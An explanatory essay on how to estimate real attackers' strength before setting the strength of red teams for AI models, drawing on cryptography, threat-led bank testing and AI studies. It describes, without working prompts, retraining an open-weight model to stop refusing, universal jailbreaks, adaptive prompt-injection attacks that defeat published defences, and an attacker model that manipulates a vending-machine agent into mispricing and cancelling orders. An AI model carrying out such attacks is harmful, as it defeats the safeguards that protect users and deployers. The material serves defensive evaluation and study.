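# Estimating What Real Attackers Can Do Before Setting the Strength of an AI Red Team

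## What red teams do and what sets their strength

A red team attacks a system with its owner's permission to find out whether the defences hold. It may consist of people, software, or both. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines a *red team* in its security glossary as a group authorised to emulate a potential adversary's capabilities, and a *red team exercise* as a simulated attack "reflecting real-world conditions".

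A red team that gets in shows the owner that there is a hole, but if it fails, the owner cannot tell from that result alone whether the defences are good or the team was weaker than future real attackers. Someone therefore has to estimate first what those attackers know, how many there are, how much they can spend and for how long. The owner should use that estimate to set the red team's strength, meaning the skill, time, money, computing power, knowledge and access the team is given.

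Conventional computer-security teams base such estimates on threat intelligence, which is evidence about real attackers' aims, resources and methods. AI developers adopted red teaming but have not always made these estimates. In *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) drew on a review of 99 papers about AI red teams and 69 about conventional ones. The AI papers did not report a pre-engagement stage, the planning that comes before an attack, and Sinha and colleagues also fault AI red teams for imitating adversaries poorly. No conventional team in the review attacked an AI component. Published papers are an imperfect guide to what companies do in private, but there are other signs that AI red teaming is loosely defined. According to *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), people now use the term so broadly that it is hard even to frame an argument about it.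 In the exercises that *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) covers, human testers had from 30 minutes to two weeks.

Software red teams also need to estimate what real attackers can do. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model trained to attack AI agents while they search the web or handle files for a user. Its developers wrote down their assumptions about the attacker's access, which lets readers dispute them. The attacker may touch a single search result, for example, or a few unimportant files, but never the user's own instruction file. It can also query its target a limited number of times and sometimes watch the target's whole run afterwards. An outsider who plants a poisoned web page would rarely see that much, so in this respect the simulated attacker is probably stronger than many real ones.

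### Three tests, with different attackers in mind

An AI developer has to worry about hostile users getting past a model's safeguards, how much harm the model could help them do, and intruders stealing the model. Draft US government guidelines, the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), address these concerns through separate practices.

Safeguards are measures that stop or detect misuse, such as refusals trained into the model, classifiers (programs that scan requests and answers for signs of harm) and account bans. In a safeguard test, the red team tries to get round them. It imitates an attacker who uses an ordinary customer account and does not break into anything. This attacker needs persistence, skill at wording requests, and enough knowledge of the subject to recognise a useful answer. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for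 safeguard evaluation* advises developers to state which attackers their safeguards have to stop, and leaves protection against theft out of scope.

How strong a red team needs to be depends heavily on whether the model is closed or open. The developer of a closed model keeps its weights (the trained numbers that make it work) private, and can watch how people use it, tighten the filters or cut someone off. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it and alter it. Zhang (2026) stresses in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that the developer then loses all of those controls and cannot take the release back. An attacker who has the weights can retrain the model to stop refusing requests. A red team that tests an open-weight model only with clever wording therefore assumes a weaker attacker than some the model will face.

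A capability test measures how much the model could help an attacker if no safeguards stood in the way. The usual measure is uplift, which is how much more someone achieves with the model than without it. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), compares an attacker's resources to a ladder leaning towards a gate. The attacker already has some rungs, such as money, expertise or a laboratory, and the question is whether the rungs the model adds make the ladder long enough. Evaluators can measure uplift directly by giving the model to one group of people and withholding it from another. In one study that CSIS cites, non-experts with a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus as non-experts with only the internet. In a laboratory trial with 153 participants, models from mid-2025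 made no significant difference to whether people completed the multistage work. Both results can be true, because a written plan doesn't provide materials or practical skill.

What a capability test finds also depends on elicitation, the effort that evaluators spend on getting the most out of a model by prompting, added tools or further training. Part of that effort usually goes into scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it use tools and carry out long tasks by itself. The U.S. AI Safety Institute recommends that evaluators push performance as high as they can and, where an attacker could push further, allow for the gap when they interpret the result. Even the number of attempts matters. Zhang asks whether five tries or a hundred better reflect what a given attacker can sustain, and the choice is not a detail. A model that succeeds on 2 per cent of independent attempts has about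 a 10 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in five, and about an 87 per cent chance in a hundred. (The attacker must also be able to tell the success from the failures, which is easy with a password and hard with a chemical recipe.)

A theft test is closest to traditional security work. Its targets are the model's weights and the research secrets behind them, and the attackers range from criminal hackers and disloyal employees to the intelligence services of leading states. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) argues that no commercial red team can fully simulate the best-resourced states. It proposes narrowing the gap by giving the team things such a state could obtain for itself: an insider's credentials, network access that stands in for an undiscovered software flaw, entry to the building, and full knowledge of the system. With this kind of help, even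 a small red team can be strong. The U.S. AI Safety Institute similarly suggests that in safeguard tests, extra access or splitting a task into smaller pieces can make up for missing time or expertise.

A company may need to assume a different attacker for each test. In the September 2025 version of its safety policy, which Zhang quotes, Google DeepMind judges that people with low to medium resources would gain the most from a model's help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but are unlikely to pose a theft threat on the level of a cybercrime syndicate. In a capability test, the more skilled attacker is not always more worrying, because an expert may gain little from a model that greatly helps a novice.

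### The components of attacker strength

Zhang divides an attacker's strength into six components: technical skill with AI, prior knowledge of the target field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Zhang grades each in four or five tiers, some of which are based on records of real attacks. The money tiers run from under $1,000 to over $10 million. Among forty terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all cost less than $50,000 in today's prices. The data are sparser for the top tiers, and Zhang calls the highest tier preliminary.

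Computing power and model access need separate estimates, although Zhang's scheme has no separate category for either. Zhang counts computing power partly as infrastructure and partly as something money buys. It matters in its own right because it allows more attempts and longer runs. Zhang reports that the UK AI Security Institute found that success on hacking tasks rose as evaluators let models produce more text. Model access ranges from a limited online service to possession of the weights. The U.S. AI Safety Institute advises developers to consider every level of access an attacker might have and to find the lowest level at which the red team succeeds.

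Two of Zhang's hypothetical attackers, a radicalised microbiologist working alone and a small gang of cybercriminals, show why a single overall grade is not enough.

| Component | Lone graduate researcher | Five-person criminal group |
|---|---|---|
| Technical skill with AI | Can run a model independently (tier 2 of 5) | Builds automated workflows around models (3 of 5) |
| Knowledge of the target field | Graduate training in microbiology (3 of 5) | Grasps the concepts, knows little about the target (2 of 5) |
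| People | One (1 of 5) | Five, informally led (2 of 5) |
| Infrastructure | Shared university laboratory (2 of 4) | Commercial attack tools, rented infrastructure (3 of 4) |
| Money | Under $1,000 (1 of 5) | $50,000 to $1 million (3 of 5) |
| Time | One to six months (4 of 5) | One day to a week (2 of 5) |

Zhang regards the two attackers as broadly similar. Adding up the tiers, which Zhang does not do, gives 13 and 15 out of 29. But they differ on every line and call for different tests. The researcher already has the textbook knowledge, so a virology quiz would measure the wrong thing. Zhang would instead have people with expertise try to plan a long project with the model's help. The gang lacks knowledge of its targets, so the test should measure whether the model supplies it, over several sessions within a short period. Grading still takes judgement. Zhang puts the researcher in the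 tier for people who run their own models, but describes someone with minimal experience beyond consumer chat products.

Developers are seldom this specific in public. Zhang compared the safety policies that twelve of them had published by April 2026. The start-up Magic came closest to fully describing a cyberattacker, with a talented computer-science undergraduate who has three months and $1 million of computing power. Others wrote only "low-skilled" or "well-resourced", and Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia described no attacker for either weapons or hacking.

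### Too weak and too strong

A red team weaker than the real attackers gives false assurance. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that a system has a hole which real attackers would find. If a team that would find such a hole 90 per cent of the time finds nothing, the chance that the hole exists drops to about 9 per cent. If the team would find it only 30 per cent of the time, the chance drops only to about 41 per cent. The two teams' reports may read alike, but the owner learns very little from the second.

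In theft tests, according to Gekker and colleagues, this happens when organisations under-resource the team, forbid tactics a real intruder would use, or never make anyone fix what the team finds. Some of them work for Irregular, a company that sells red-teaming, and they disclose that their recommendations could enlarge its market. Other evidence also supports their concern. Published exercises last two weeks at most, but planning took more than 20 days in about three quarters of the 272 American terrorism cases that Zhang uses to grade time. Zhang treats the figures as a rough proxy, and few of the plotters resembled someone misusing a chatbot, but a tester who has only an afternoon clearly does not represent them.

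A red team that is too strong causes different problems. The most obvious is waste, since elite testers are scarce and expensive, and they could spend the months it takes to simulate a state's attack on a model no state wants testing for likelier threats. It can also harm legitimate users. If a developer tightens safeguards until even the most skilled attacker gets nothing, the model will probably also refuse honest chemists and security engineers. CSIS warns against restricting models that are good at hacking so heavily that defenders cannot use them. After OpenAI's own models broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July 2026, Hugging Face used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 logged events in hours instead of days.

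A standard can also be too high for anyone to meet. Zhang recounts that in February 2026 Anthropic acknowledged that even extensive evaluation could not rule out Claude Opus 4.6 helping "moderately-resourced state programs" towards weapons of mass destruction, and that a clear answer might soon be impossible to get. If release depended on such proof, every sufficiently capable model would fail, and the test would no longer separate safer models from more dangerous ones. Gekker and colleagues want demanding specifications but concede that some organisations may reject rules that are too rigid. Evidence of this error is thinner than evidence of the opposite one and consists largely of warnings, perhaps because no one files an incident report when a user is excluded or a budget is wasted.

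Nobody can avoid both errors by copying attackers exactly. The U.S. AI Safety Institute notes that a developer may lack an attacker's time, infrastructure or rare expertise, and that a faithful imitation may be too dangerous or unethical to attempt. It suggests leaving a margin of safety between the risk measured before release and the risk expected in the world, and making that margin larger where the harm would be worse or the estimate is less certain. Estimates can also become outdated. The AI Security Institute notes, in presenting an example safety case (a structured argument that a system's risks are acceptable), that someone may discover a new jailbreak (a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards), or that steps towards harm that don't involve AI may become easier.

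There are four main views on how to estimate what real attackers can do. The first is to test against the strongest plausible attacker, on the reasoning that a defence that stops that attacker will stop the rest. The second is to imitate attackers whom investigators have already observed, using the same methods and resources. The third is to fix a reference attacker, a written description of the opponent the defence must withstand, before testing begins. The fourth is that developers should estimate the cost and probability of an attack and set the red team's strength from those figures.

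## The case for testing against the strongest attacker

The advice to assume the strongest attacker comes from cryptography. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs set out six requirements for a military cipher in *La cryptographie militaire*. The second, now called Kerckhoffs's principle, is that the system must not depend on secrecy and must be able to fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. Only the key has to stay secret, and the correspondents must be able to change it.

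Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should hold out for longer than some authorities' estimate of the attacker implied. They held that a wartime order matters for only three or four hours, so a cipher need only hold out that long. Kerckhoffs replied that some messages stay sensitive for longer, such as those from the commander of a besieged town to the army coming to relieve it. An enemy who has solved one message can also instantly read every other message sent with the same key, which the estimate left out even if it was right about the first message.

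In 1949 the American mathematician Claude Shannon assumed in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* that "the enemy knows the system being used". Shannon expected some readers to find this unrealistic, but defended the assumption as "pessimistic and hence safe", and as realistic in the long run because the enemy will probably find out how the system works.

One objection is that "strongest" has no upper limit. Shannon addressed this problem by separating what the enemy knows from how much work the enemy can do. Perfect secrecy is possible even against an enemy with unlimited time and staff, but it requires as many possible keys as possible messages. For practical ciphers, Shannon proposed a more modest standard. Finding the key should take so many hours of work that the enemy gives up, or finishes only after the information has lost its value.

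Those hours are easy to overestimate. A simple substitution cipher, which swaps each letter of the alphabet for another, has about 400 trillion trillion possible keys. A machine that tried a million keys a second would need trillions of years. Yet Shannon calculated that just counting how often each letter appears in a 200-letter message rules out all but about one key in a trillion. A designer therefore has to worry about the method that takes the least work, even if nobody has thought of it yet. Shannon observed that many ciphers had resisted every known method until new ones broke them.

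### Why a modest estimate can fail

AI developers can rarely prove that a safeguard works, whereas cryptographers sometimes can. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. A test that finds no failures is therefore only as convincing as the effort that went into breaking the system, which is a reason to make that effort as large as possible.

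Attackers also change their methods when they meet a defence, and Zhang notes that they need only one successful exploit while defenders must guard every route. This is clearly true of theft, since a thief who copies a model's weights keeps them, but less clearly true of misuse. OpenAI argues that the safeguards on its model GPT-5.6 can still prevent severe harm after an attacker has succeeded at one step. If someone needs ten forbidden answers and has an even chance of getting each one, with no second tries, the chance of getting all ten is about one in a thousand. But a universal jailbreak, which works on almost any request, would remove most of that protection. OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU hours, equivalent to one specialised AI chip running for about 80 years, to search automatically for such jailbreaks.

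An estimate of attackers must also stay true for as long as the system is in use. Gantmann and Akhawe's *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire* points out that people who cite Kerckhoffs often forget his requirement that users be able to change the key. The developer of a closed model can similarly update a filter when a new jailbreak appears. Once the weights are public, the developer can't update the copies people have downloaded. Those copies will still exist when attackers have better tools, and nobody has threat intelligence about the attackers of five years from now.

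### OpenAI trains its own model to do harm

OpenAI applied this reasoning before it released the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained versions of gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, and measured the results. OpenAI did not release these versions. Other developers had estimated the dangers of their open-weight models by reporting how often the models refused harmful requests, but refusal rates are little evidence of what a model will do after an attacker retrains it.

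The simulated attacker understands machine learning, can collect specialist data, and has strong infrastructure for reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding the outputs the trainer wants. This attacker has a seven-figure dollar budget for computing power but could not build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. The last assumption sets a sensible upper limit on "strongest", because anyone who could build such a model would have little need for OpenAI's. Setting the limit still requires a judgement about real people. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes testing a "reasonable range of ways a malicious party could feasibly modify the model", and someone has to decide what is reasonable and feasible.

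Further training easily brought the model's refusal rate for unsafe requests close to zero, and the model could keep its general abilities. Making it more capable was harder. OpenAI measured capability against its "High" threshold, which a model reaches in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. Wallace and colleagues compared the retrained model with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below that threshold.

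| | Biology | Hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Extra training | Specialist questions and practice with a web browser | 264 competition exercises, with a terminal and a browser |
| Against o3 | One point better on one of OpenAI's four tests, worse on the other three; about equal on average in outside tests | Worse on every test |
| Against other open-weight models | Generally the most capable, by small margins | Not compared |
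| Main weakness | Stayed below human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols | Solved none of the simulated networks without hints |

The hacking version improved slightly on professional-level exercises, but by less than the margin of error. Most of its failures came from managing time badly, misusing its tools or giving up too soon, and had little to do with security knowledge. Wallace and colleagues also estimated that it would need 367 attempts per exercise to solve 75 per cent of the professional set. A well-resourced attacker might accept that many attempts when searching open-source code offline, but so many failures would probably deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live network. The test was built around a very strong attacker, but it also gave some information about which attackers could use the result.

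OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the retrained model did not reach the High threshold in either field. Wallace and colleagues also found that, on most biology tests, some other open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. These findings contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the tests and made 17 recommendations, six of them urgent. Several concerned one test, which measures how well a model finds errors in laboratory protocols. The older o3 had already beaten the expert standard on the three other biology tests, so this one could largely decide whether a new model counted as High. OpenAI says it asked outsiders to review the retraining rather than repeat it because the retraining took so many resources. The worst-case figures therefore depend mainly on OpenAI's skill at making its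 model dangerous, although the nonprofit SecureBio helped run some of the biology tests.

Wallace and colleagues admit that their attacker may have been too weak. Their training data were small and incomplete, their scaffolding was simple, and they did not try restoring the dangerous biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. They also did not retrain the other open-weight models they used for comparison, so they probably underestimated how dangerous those could become. This makes the comparison fairly cautious, but they warn that such comparisons can mislead over time, because a series of releases, each only slightly more capable than the last, could eventually reach a dangerous level.

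The study simulated an expert team with at least a million dollars, even though the High threshold in biology concerns help for novices. Wallace and colleagues treat the expert team's result as an upper limit on what a novice could get. Novices can also use experts' work directly, since "uncensored" versions of many open-weight models are already public. A novice does not need to be able to retrain a model if a skilled person has done it and posted the result online.

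### What adaptive attackers did to published defences

Much of the evidence that weak tests mislead comes from tests of safeguards against jailbreaks and prompt injections (instructions an attacker hides in material a model will read, such as an email or a web page). In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences. They used adaptive attackers, which changed their approach to suit each defence and had ample computing power.

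Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the defences, although most of the papers that introduced those defences had reported success rates near zero. One defence had stopped 98 per cent of the fixed attacks in a standard test, but 96 per cent of the adaptive attacks got through. The researchers also ran a competition with more than 500 human participants. On a selected set of scenarios, automated search succeeded in 69 per cent, while the participants collectively succeeded in all of them.

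Another result roughly measures how much Shannon's assumption matters. One of the defences relied partly on a check that the attacker was not supposed to know about. Attackers without that knowledge got through 76 per cent of the time, and attackers with full knowledge got through 95 per cent of the time, so secrecy helped, but not enough to rely on.

Some researchers have since required adaptive attacks in their own work. Every figure in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) comes from an attacker who knows the defence, except the figures for one defence, which the researchers lacked the resources to test this way and labelled accordingly. They don't present their results as corrections to the original papers, because those papers used an easier test. This seems fair, since a defence may well have stopped the attacks its inventors tried, but it is a mistake to assume that it will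 also stop the next ones.

If every defence fails, though, the test is not much use for choosing between them. Nasr and colleagues warn against ranking the 12 defences by their results, since each was tested under different conditions. One reply is that some defences do hold. *Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) describes a system with a fixed boundary that controls who can authorise an action, plus a softer defence made of instructions to the model. Adaptive attackers failed in all 12 attempts to authorise an action, even with an insider's knowledge. They sometimes got past the softer defence, but only to change the task or the format, such as by making the model write a haiku. Twelve failures alone would be consistent with a true success rate of about 20 per cent, so the researchers' exhaustive check of the boundary's rules is stronger evidence.

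*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026), which covers a defence placed outside the model, provides weaker evidence. Over three runs, attacks succeeded 4.2 per cent of the time before the attacker adapted and 2.6 per cent afterwards. This drop is strange, because adapting should help an attacker. It may be due to chance, or the adaptive attacker may have been weak, and only a test with a stronger attacker could settle which.

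A defence that fails against the strongest attacker may still be worth having. Nasr and colleagues accept that filters are easy to install and can block unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks. Their reply is sensible, but it partly supports the other views, because a test against the strongest attacker does not measure how many weaker attackers a filter stops.

When a defence fails a test, the result also doesn't show who else could repeat the attack. Nasr and colleagues say they wanted to know whether each defence works, not how hard it is to break. They argue that if a cluster of ordinary AI chips can beat a defence within a day, nobody should compare its security to that of a cipher. That is true, but a day on such a cluster may be easy for a criminal group to get and out of reach for a teenager. To find out who could repeat the attack, an owner can start with the strongest attacker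 and then take away knowledge, access and computing power until the attack stops working. The U.S. AI Safety Institute recommends doing this for access. One advantage of starting with the strongest attacker is that the owner can skip these extra tests if that attacker fails.

### A very capable attacker with realistic access

A middle form of the view gives the attacker as much skill as possible but only the access that a real one would have. OpenAI took this approach with *GPT-Red*, which can alter only one search result or similar item, or a few unimportant files, and can test its attacks a limited number of times. The rules for prompt injections also settle finer points:

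- **It may change** a set part of a web page, such as an advertisement, when it attacks with images.
- **It may see** the user's latest message, the original text it is going to replace and, often, the probabilities behind the target's words.
- **It may not change** the user's instruction file, other privileged files, or the way the search tool itself works.
- **It may not submit** an attack that breaks the rules of the exercise, which can include limits on length and format. Automatic checks reject such attacks, and GPT-Red earns nothing for them in training.

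Similar rules apply to jailbreaks. GPT-Red gets no credit for supplying harmful text and asking the target to translate it, because the answer would give an attacker nothing new. Its attacks must also resemble a plausible conversation with a user.

Within these limits, OpenAI made the attacker very strong. It started from GPT-5.5, its best model at the time, and trained GPT-Red with about as much computing power as it uses for reinforcement learning on its main models. On scenarios from a 2025 public competition, GPT-Red successfully attacked GPT-5.1 more often than human red-teamers had. OpenAI's researchers say people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red misses.

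OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, and the results show why a strong attacker remains useful after a defence improves. All the original human attacks from the competition failed against GPT-5.6, so they no longer revealed any weakness. GPT-Red succeeded less than 4 per cent of the time in the same scenarios. But on harder sets of attacks and situations kept out of training, GPT-5.6 resisted only about 50 to 89 per cent of attacks, depending on the set. One of these sets contained the stronger half of a group of GPT-Red's attacks, after GPT-5.6 had trained on the weaker half.

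An attacker with realistic access can still be unrealistic in other ways. OpenAI ran the competition scenarios without the additional protections that surround its products, and its researchers say this makes attacks succeed more often than they would in practice. In another exercise, GPT-Red attacked an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red lowered the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, got the agent to order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancelled another customer's order. But OpenAI had given GPT-Red a description of the agent and a simulation to practise on. An outsider would have had to build these or do without them. GPT-Red's attacks also don't always work on other models, so a weaker attacker could not rely on copying them.

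This compromise works best where the system's design limits what an attacker can access. A developer can work out who can edit a web page or send an email to an agent, and write rules to match. An open-weight model has no such limits, because everyone who downloads it has full access. The developer then has to decide how much skill, data and computing power to assume, which are much harder to infer from the design.

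## The case for imitating attackers already observed

One way to decide how much skill and time to assume attackers have is to study people who have already attacked similar systems. Investigators work out how these attackers got in, what they did next and what they wanted, and the red team then attacks the same way. Financial regulators have turned this approach into a detailed procedure, which is now law in the European Union.

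### How a threat-led test works

British regulators have run such tests since 2014 under the CBEST programme. The European Central Bank (ECB) publishes a similar framework, TIBER-EU, which national authorities may adopt. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since 17 January 2025, makes "threat-led penetration testing" compulsory for financial firms that the authorities select. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (European Commission, 2025) sets out the detailed rules, which mirror TIBER-EU. Where the two differ, only DORA and its technical standards are binding, according to ECB guidance (2025).

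A small group of senior staff at the bank runs the test and keeps it secret from their colleagues, because security staff who knew about it would be more alert and the bank would look safer than it is. In CBEST, the regulator names the services whose failure would seriously harm customers or the financial system, and the bank lists the computer systems behind those services. The regulator and the bank agree on what the red team will try to do to each system, such as stealing its data or stopping it from working.

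An outside company then writes the intelligence report. Under the EU rules, a bank may use its own staff to run the test but not to write this report. The company must normally assign a manager with at least five years' experience in threat intelligence and a colleague with at least two. These analysts study the bank as an attacker would, looking for leaked passwords, exposed servers and revealing posts by employees. They also work out which groups are likely to attack, why and how. This typically takes about four weeks in the EU, while the Bank of England's *CBEST Implementation Guide* puts the whole intelligence phase at about ten weeks.

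The analysts turn the most serious threats into scenarios that follow an attack from first approach to final damage. The scenarios are fictional but draw on real attacks, and the Bank of England wants them to show what is "probable rather than theoretically possible". In the EU, the analysts' report must include at least one attack that makes a service unavailable, one that corrupts data and one that exposes secrets, and the leader of the bank's test team picks at least three scenarios. The testers then write a plan that names the attacker they will simulate, the methods they may use and the "flags" they will try to capture, such as access to a particular database. Both the bank and the authority must approve the plan.

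The red team attacks the systems that customers use. It may research and trick employees, exploit software flaws and move from one machine to another. It must not destroy equipment without permission, deliberately interrupt a critical service or enter systems outside the agreed scope. In CBEST, the bank may let the testers reach a position from which they could do serious damage, as long as they stop there.

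Real attackers may prepare for months and ignore the law, so testers who get stuck can receive a "leg-up", such as a login or a description of the internal network. Under the ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025), a leg-up should not give testers the flag itself or turn off security controls. The bank can also brief the analysts beforehand, but only with information an advanced attacker could have found with more time and no legal or ethical limits. Gekker and colleagues proposed similar help for red teams that imitate state attackers when testing AI companies.

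Afterwards, the testers and the bank's defenders go through the attack together. The bank then has to produce a plan for fixing the weaknesses, though nobody passes or fails. CBEST testers also give an opinion on how much further they would have got with more time and resources. From this, the bank can estimate how far the red team fell short of the attacker it was imitating.

Article 26 of the European Union's DORA, *Advanced testing of ICT tools, systems and processes based on TLPT* (2022), requires a test at least once every three years, though an authority can change this frequency for a particular firm. According to *DORA*, guidance from Austria's financial regulator, the FMA, critical systems also need simpler tests at least once a year. The Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments* gives no fixed interval between tests.

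| | Firms covered | Frequency | Length of the attack phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBEST | UK firms that the regulator selects, or that volunteer | When the regulator or firm asks, or after an incident | About 14 weeks, including planning |
| TIBER-EU | Mainly firms important to the financial system | Every three years as the norm | At least 12 weeks |
| DORA | EU financial firms that the authorities identify | At least every three years, unless the authority decides otherwise | At least 12 weeks |

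Testing every three years may suit a bank whose core systems change slowly, but an AI developer that did the same would release many models between tests.

### From a named group to a test plan

Red teams that imitate a particular group often describe its behaviour with ATT&CK, a public catalogue of what intruders do, maintained by the American nonprofit MITRE. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) explains ATT&CK's two main levels. A tactic is what the attacker wants to achieve at some stage, such as getting in or taking data out. A technique is a particular way of doing it, such as emailing a malicious attachment to a chosen employee.

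An analyst collects reports about an attacker group, matches each action to a technique in a shared catalogue and puts the techniques in order. The red team then carries out the same techniques, with its own tools if necessary. Because everyone uses the same catalogue, the defenders can check afterwards which techniques they blocked, noticed or missed.

In the Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025), Britain's National Cyber Security Centre describes two groups with very different methods. Scattered Spider, a group of English-speaking criminals, has persuaded IT helpdesks to reset passwords and the second factor that protects a login. Volt Typhoon, which has targeted critical infrastructure in the United States, uses valid logins and tools already on the victim's network so that its activity looks normal. A company could do well against a red team imitating Scattered Spider, which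 would test whether the helpdesk checks who is calling, and still do badly against one imitating Volt Typhoon, which would test whether anyone notices a legitimate account behaving oddly.

A red team can imitate observed attackers and still adapt its methods. Under TIBER-EU, analysts can suggest new methods if the usual ones are unlikely to capture a flag, and the testers can change their plan during the attack if the bank and the authority approve. Replaying a fixed script would repeat the mistake that Nasr and colleagues exposed in published AI defences.

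A list of techniques is still weak evidence of an attacker's strength, because a novice and an expert can both send a malicious attachment. The EU rules require the intelligence report to cover each attacker's likely motives, targets and methods, but not budget or headcount. The Bank of England, by contrast, expects information about attackers' resources to shape the test plan. In the EU, threat intelligence affects what the red team does more than how strong it is, because the rules set much of its strength. An external team normally has at least a manager with five years' experience and two testers with two years each, and it attacks for at least 12 weeks. If all three worked full-time for 12 weeks, they would spend 36 person-weeks on the test, whether they were imitating a street gang or a spy agency.

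### Most attackers take the cheapest route that works

The main argument for imitation comes from security economics. Cormac Herley and Dinei Florêncio, and separately Luca Allodi and Fabio Massacci, have argued that most attackers choose the easiest method that gets them what they want. Allodi and Massacci's "work-averse" attacker has no reason to develop a new method while an old one still works.

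Suppose a thief can spend $1,000 on phishing emails with a 10 per cent chance of getting into a company, or $200,000 on an unknown software flaw that works 90 per cent of the time. If the thief can keep trying, a successful break-in costs an average of $10,000 by email and about $222,000 through the flaw. The thief will use email until the company makes it about 22 times as expensive. A red team that spends its whole budget looking for the flaw may find a real weakness that this thief wouldn't use.

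Results from CBEST are consistent with this. In the 13 assessments of banks and other firms that the Bank of England reviewed for 2025, the red teams most often imitated highly capable state hackers, organised criminals and malicious insiders. But many of the weaknesses they exploited were basic, such as unpatched software, weak passwords, passwords kept in spreadsheets, and helpdesks that barely checked callers' identities. The review counts 469 successful tactics, about 36 per assessment, but not the failed ones, so it can't be used to calculate a success rate. It also doesn't prove that a beginner could have done the same, since the testers were experienced and could ask for help.

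Sinha and colleagues apply the argument to AI. They point out that attackers will use whichever weakness is easier to exploit, whether it is in the model or in the ordinary software around it. A red team that attacks only the model can therefore miss the most likely way in. They also cite criticism of jailbreak research for ignoring other ways to get the same material. If a web search gives someone the same instructions, a jailbreak that extracts them from a model adds little danger. Sinha and colleagues want AI red teams to write profiles of attackers from threat intelligence and their own system records, and to update them often. Theirs is a position paper, which argues for this approach but reports no experiment comparing it with others.

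The economic argument applies to most attackers but not all, which limits what it can justify. A criminal who wants money can move on to an easier victim, but a state that wants one company's model can't get it anywhere else and may pay for the expensive route. One exceptional attacker could also do more harm than thousands of ordinary ones. The cheapest route also changes when defenders close it or a new tool makes another one cheaper.

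### Google DeepMind's study of real attacks

Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind used records of real attacks to decide how to test AI models. They analysed more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, which Google's Threat Intelligence Group had catalogued. Their examples are often mundane, such as looking up published software flaws, asking for help with scripts and trying to make fraudulent business emails more persuasive. Their main evidence on AI misuse was how known hacking groups from more than 20 countries used Gemini, Google's own model. That evidence doesn't cover unknown groups or the use of competitors' models.

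From this and other records of cyber incidents, the researchers chose seven typical attack chains, meaning sequences of steps from first research to final damage:

- phishing, which tricks people into giving access or information
- malware, including ransomware
- denial of service, which overwhelms a system until it stops working
- interception of messages between two parties
- SQL injection, which attacks a website's database
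- cross-site scripting, which plants malicious code in web pages
- attacks on software flaws that are not yet publicly known.

They favoured attacks that were common, severe and likely to benefit from AI, so the seven are not a representative sample of all attacks.

Rodriguez and colleagues then looked for bottlenecks, which they defined as stages that took at least 10 per cent of an attack's total resources. They based the resource estimates on a separate survey, not on the 12,000 attempts. In the survey, ten Google security experts estimated what it would take to repeat 13 major attacks from 2010 to 2023. To keep the estimates comparable, the experts assumed that a Google security expert of median skill would do all the work without AI.

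| Stage of the attack | Average share of cost | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| Researching the target | 19% | 7 of 13 |
| Preparing the malicious tools | 36% | 9 of 13 |
| Delivering them | 8% | 4 of 13 |
| Exploiting a weakness | 10% | 4 of 13 |
| Installing a lasting foothold | 3% | 2 of 13 |
| Controlling it remotely | 6% | 3 of 13 |
| Carrying out the final aim | 18% | 5 of 13 |

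Preparing the tools cost about $207,000 on average, or roughly five months' pay for one expert at the survey's assumed salary of $500,000. The final stage cost $525,000 on average, but only $16,500 if the 2020 SolarWinds espionage campaign is excluded. A red team planned around the typical attack would have been badly unprepared for SolarWinds. The survey estimates what it would cost to repeat an attack, not how much the original attackers could afford to spend. The researchers picked attacks with exceptional impact, so the figures are of little use for estimating the cost of ordinary crime.

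Rodriguez and colleagues tested an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 unpublished hacking challenges related to the bottlenecks. It solved 11, including four of the 28 medium challenges and one of the 12 hard ones. It succeeded 40 per cent of the time at avoiding detection and similar tasks, but only about 6 per cent of the time at exploiting software flaws. With so few challenges in each group, one more success could have changed these rates by several percentage points. The model often failed because it made simple errors in commands or repeated small variations of an approach that didn't work.

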